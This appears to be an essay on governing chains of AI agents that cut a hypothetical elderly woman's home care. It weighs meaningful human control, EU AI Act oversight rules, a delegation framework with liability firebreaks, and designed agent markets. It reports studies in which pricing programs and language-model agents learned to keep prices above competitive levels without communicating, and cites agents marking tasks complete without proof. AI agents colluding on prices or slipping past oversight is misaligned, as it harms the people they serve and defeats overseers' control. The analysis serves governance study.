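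The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed the system or uses it to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. She can meet this condition well before the event. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits somebody, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

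A system can therefore meet both conditions with nobody in the loop. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a commander needn't be close to an attack in time or place to control it. A commander who knew a weapon thoroughly, and sent it only where it would act as she intended, could stay in control without approving each shot. But they doubt that following the procedure is enough, because the commander would also have to judge, for example, whether the enemy could tamper with the software.

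Conversely, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop for every attack but has little control, because he has no information that would give him grounds to refuse. Knowledge and responsibility can also be split between people. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This fails the tracing condition, which requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use.

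Marta's town could easily have the same gap. An engineer at the staffing firm knows the scheduling agent drops evening visits first, because evening carers are harder to find. The town's head of social services knows she will be blamed if something goes wrong, but thinks the agents cut the least useful visits. She could close the gap without approving any plans, for example by running the agents on fifty old cases and studying what they cut.

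Whether the agents meet the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to belong to human beings but don't specify which ones. Marta's plan changed when the committee's budget did, so the agents track the committee's reasons. To test whether they also track her needs, someone could tell the planning agent that she can no longer get out of a chair alone and see whether the evening visits come back.

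The two conditions also don't guarantee a good result, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control, and so is a committee that knows its budget will leave people sleeping in chairs. The conditions test whether people are still principals but can't show whether anyone benefits.

Meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions requires training and testing, and a town would have to give up any automated chain that nobody there could understand. There is no agreed threshold for how reliably a system must respond to reasons. They sketch how their account would apply to self-driving cars, where separate lanes could keep a car away from cyclists it can't handle, but they didn't try it on a working system.

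### What EU law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers the people who oversee a running system that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, whoever supplies such a system must enable its overseers to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists other powers that overseers need, including overriding a decision and interrupting the system with something like a stop button. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

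An overseer doesn't have to approve every decision. It can be enough to be "on the loop", monitoring the agents and able to step in. Marta's town would fail the test with nobody watching the agents.

The Act would probably cover her case, because its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to reduce or withdraw essential public services. If her son had hired the same agents with his own money, they probably wouldn't count as high-risk, even though the effect on her would be the same.

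The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A town that installed its budget agent this year could therefore have until then to comply.

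Article 14 fits a single system better than a chain. When one firm builds another's AI into a high-risk system, Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the builder needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for firms that don't. This would help if the scheduling agent were a component of the town's system, but it belongs to a staffing firm that runs it for many customers, and the planning agent only sends it requests. It isn't clear that the three agents would count as one system. If they don't, the town's overseer can stop the budget agent but has no power over the other two. Pressing the stop button might not help Marta anyway, because by then the scheduling agent may have sent her evening carer to somebody else. In a chain, an overseer needs to be able to undo the agents' changes as well as stop the agents.

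Oversight also takes staff time. If the town has 2,000 clients and the agents revise every plan weekly, reviewing each plan for five minutes would take 167 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs. If only one plan in twenty involves a cut, one person could review all the cuts in about eight hours a week. Even then, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them, and people get worse at supervising a system as they use it more. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button, but the town would have to slip some bad plans in among the good ones to learn whether the overseer would press it. The rules don't yet apply to any high-risk system, so there is no record of how well they work.

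### Authority and proof along the chain

In their delegation paper, Tomašev and colleagues describe what each agent should hand to the next and what it should get back. Their framework works roughly like this:

1. Before delegating, an agent divides the task until somebody can check each part.
2. It passes on permission for that part only, and later agents can narrow the permission but never widen it.
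3. Each agent checks the work of the one below it and signs a report. The agent above checks both the work and the report.
4. An agent stays responsible for everything it accepted. If the scheduling agent fails, the town claims from the care company, which claims from the staffing firm.
5. At certain points, which they call "liability firebreaks", an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

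Marta's chain could do well on this test because every permission and signature is in order. The planning agent may spend €250 a week on her, and the scheduling agent may book carers but not change the budget. The signed reports show that ten carers came to ten visits, with the time of each.

The difficulty begins with the first step, because nobody can easily verify that Marta is well looked after. The agents therefore divide her care into parts that somebody can check, such as whether the carer arrived at 8:02 and whether Marta took her tablets. None of these parts covers the four empty evenings. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that when success is partly a matter of preference, a person usually has to specify what counts as success. Here that could mean asking Marta, or the carer who finds her in the chair.

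A firebreak before any cut in visits would help more, but only if the planning agent had to stop and ask. If it could accept liability instead, and the care company expected one successful claim of €5,000 for every thousand cuts, liability would cost €5 a cut, less than having a social worker look into each one. The company would sensibly choose liability, and Marta would be compensated after a fall. Like the rules on attributing contracts, accepting liability settles who pays but doesn't put anyone in charge. The town should require the agent to ask before any cut that could cause serious harm.

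Tomašev and colleagues warn that asking a person can create what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a human with no real control is in the chain mainly to take the blame. To limit approval fatigue, they suggest asking for more of an overseer's attention only when a case is uncertain or unusual.

All this checking takes time and computing power, so the paper proposes letting small, routine tasks skip it. The paper also warns that poorer users may be unable to afford safety, and proposes a minimum level for everyone. It reports no trial of the framework, and the systems agents used when it was written supplied only parts of what the framework requires. AP2, a payment protocol, lets a person sign a limit on what an agent may spend, but it can't hold back payment until someone has checked the work. A2A, a protocol agents use to exchange tasks, lets an agent mark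 a task as complete without attaching any proof.

### Designing the market instead

The other three tests take the market around the agents as given, but in *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that people should design it. They classify a "sandbox economy" by whether somebody planned it (intentional) or it grew as people adopted agents (emergent), and by how much events inside it affect the economy outside (permeable or impermeable). They expect an emergent, highly permeable economy unless people act to prevent it.

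The market that arranges Marta's care emerged as three organisations adopted agents for their own reasons. It is also permeable, since the results reach her bedroom the same evening. A fully impermeable market couldn't deliver any care, but the town could make its part less permeable by delaying every cut in care by a week. It can't do much about the rest, because permeability depends on what everyone in the market does.

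One proposal is to auction scarce resources. Everyone's agent gets the same amount of a special currency, so richer people can't outbid poorer ones. The auction counts as fair if it passes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that nobody would swap their own purchases and leftover currency for somebody else's.

Suppose Marta and her neighbour Piet each get 100 tokens a week, and bidding sets the price at 10 tokens for a morning visit and 20 for an evening visit. Marta buys seven mornings and one evening and has 10 tokens left. Piet needs help on only two mornings, so he has 80 left. Marta doesn't envy him, since she could have bought what he did. The auction therefore passes the envy test, even though Marta has no evening visit on six nights a week and sleeps in her chair. Equal budgets don't account for unequal needs, which is why Dworkin added an insurance scheme to compensate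 people with disabilities. The town could give Marta more tokens, but someone would first have to assess how much help she needs.

Tomašev and colleagues raise other problems with auctions. More capable agents may bid better with the same money, and people who have no agent, or don't want one, may get nothing.

Another proposal is to organise agents around a public "mission", such as keeping old people safe at home. This comes closest to a test of whether people benefit, because somebody has to say what the market is for. Whether people do benefit then depends on how success is measured. If agents earned money for each night that a client spent out of hospital, they might keep someone at home who needed hospital care. Tomašev and colleagues cite critics of missions in ordinary economic policy, who warn of this kind of side effect, and of governments that favour particular firms or solve the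 wrong problem from the top down.

A designed market would be by far the most expensive of the four options. It needs secure identities for agents, permanent records, a way to stop one person from posing as a hundred, and perhaps a new currency. Early studies of auctions between agents have had promising results when the agents took account of the future. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots, such as managing a university's electricity or sharing out water among farms, before anyone relies on such a market.

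### Where the tests disagree

Two changes to Marta's chain make the disagreement clearer. In the first, the town hires a clerk who sees a summary of every plan and has a stop button, but the summary doesn't mention evenings. In the second, the head of social services has tested the agents, made sure they restore visits when a client gets weaker, and accepted responsibility for the results, but nobody watches the agents day to day.

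| Version of the chain | Meaningful human control | Article 14 | Intelligent delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | Fails | Fails | Can pass |
| With the clerk | Fails | May pass a checklist | Can pass |
| With the tested agents | Passes | Fails | Can pass |

(The sandbox economy isn't in the table because it is a way of judging the whole market, which is the same in all three versions.)

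Marta is probably best off with the tested agents. The clerk is involved in every plan but cannot know about her evenings. Still, Article 14 guards against a problem that the tracing condition can miss. The staffing firm may update its agent in May, and what the head of social services learned in March would then no longer be true. If nobody is watching, she might not find out until winter. She could test the agents again after each update and have somebody review the cuts, which would take about eight hours a week.

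The delegation framework is easier to satisfy in all three versions because the town decides what the agents have to prove. If the town required a signed report on how Marta spends her nights, every version would fail. The committee can't use any of the tests to work out how much it ought to spend on her.

### When many agents cause the harm

So far the harm comes from one chain, and a determined son could trace it back to the committee. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) considers harder cases, where many agents together cause the harm, and asks whether the person harmed can reach anyone with the authority to put it right.

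Suppose agents for thirty towns bargain with agents for dozens of care companies. Short visits are easiest to staff, so the agents offer more of them, and within a year nearly every contract is for fifteen-minute visits. Marta's carer no longer has time to wash her. The town tells her son that it buys the standard visit, the care company tells him that this is all the towns will pay for, and both are right. Baronchelli's point is that nobody authorised the terms that came to prevail across the contracts, even though people authorised each bargain.

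He has evidence that agents can arrive at such terms by themselves. In market simulations by Calvano and colleagues, simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language models, and small changes in the instructions' wording affected how far prices rose. Baronchelli and his co-authors had groups of language-model agents play a game in which each earned a reward for choosing the same name as its partner. A group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference alone, so examining the agents one at a time would have missed it.

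This case is hard for any test that checks each link separately. Marta's town can stop its own agent, but the other 29 will keep buying short visits. Liability passes back along the contracts until it reaches a firm that did what its contract required. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions and lets them complain to an authority about a breach, but there may be no breach here. The tracing condition at least identifies the problem correctly, because no person both understands how the standard arose and answers for it. But it doesn't give Marta anyone to turn to.

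Tomašev and colleagues suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that the law could treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable body, much as it treats a company. That might work for agents that act as a team. But unlike a company, the agents of thirty towns have no shared money or directors, so Marta could win her case against a body that can't pay her or change anything.

Baronchelli rejects the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that disorder calls for a single sovereign. He thinks it more likely that a few large platforms will each govern their own agents strictly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide power among different institutions, as markets do. For home care, a regulator could set a minimum length for visits, a competition authority could investigate prices, and an ombudsman could order a town to restore one person's care. All three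 would need access to many firms' records, and the regulator would need power over every town that buys care.

After the 2010 crash, financial exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades the same evening because they had a record of every trade and the power to undo it. Home care has no such record, so a regulator would first have to find out that thirty towns were buying the same fifteen minutes of care.
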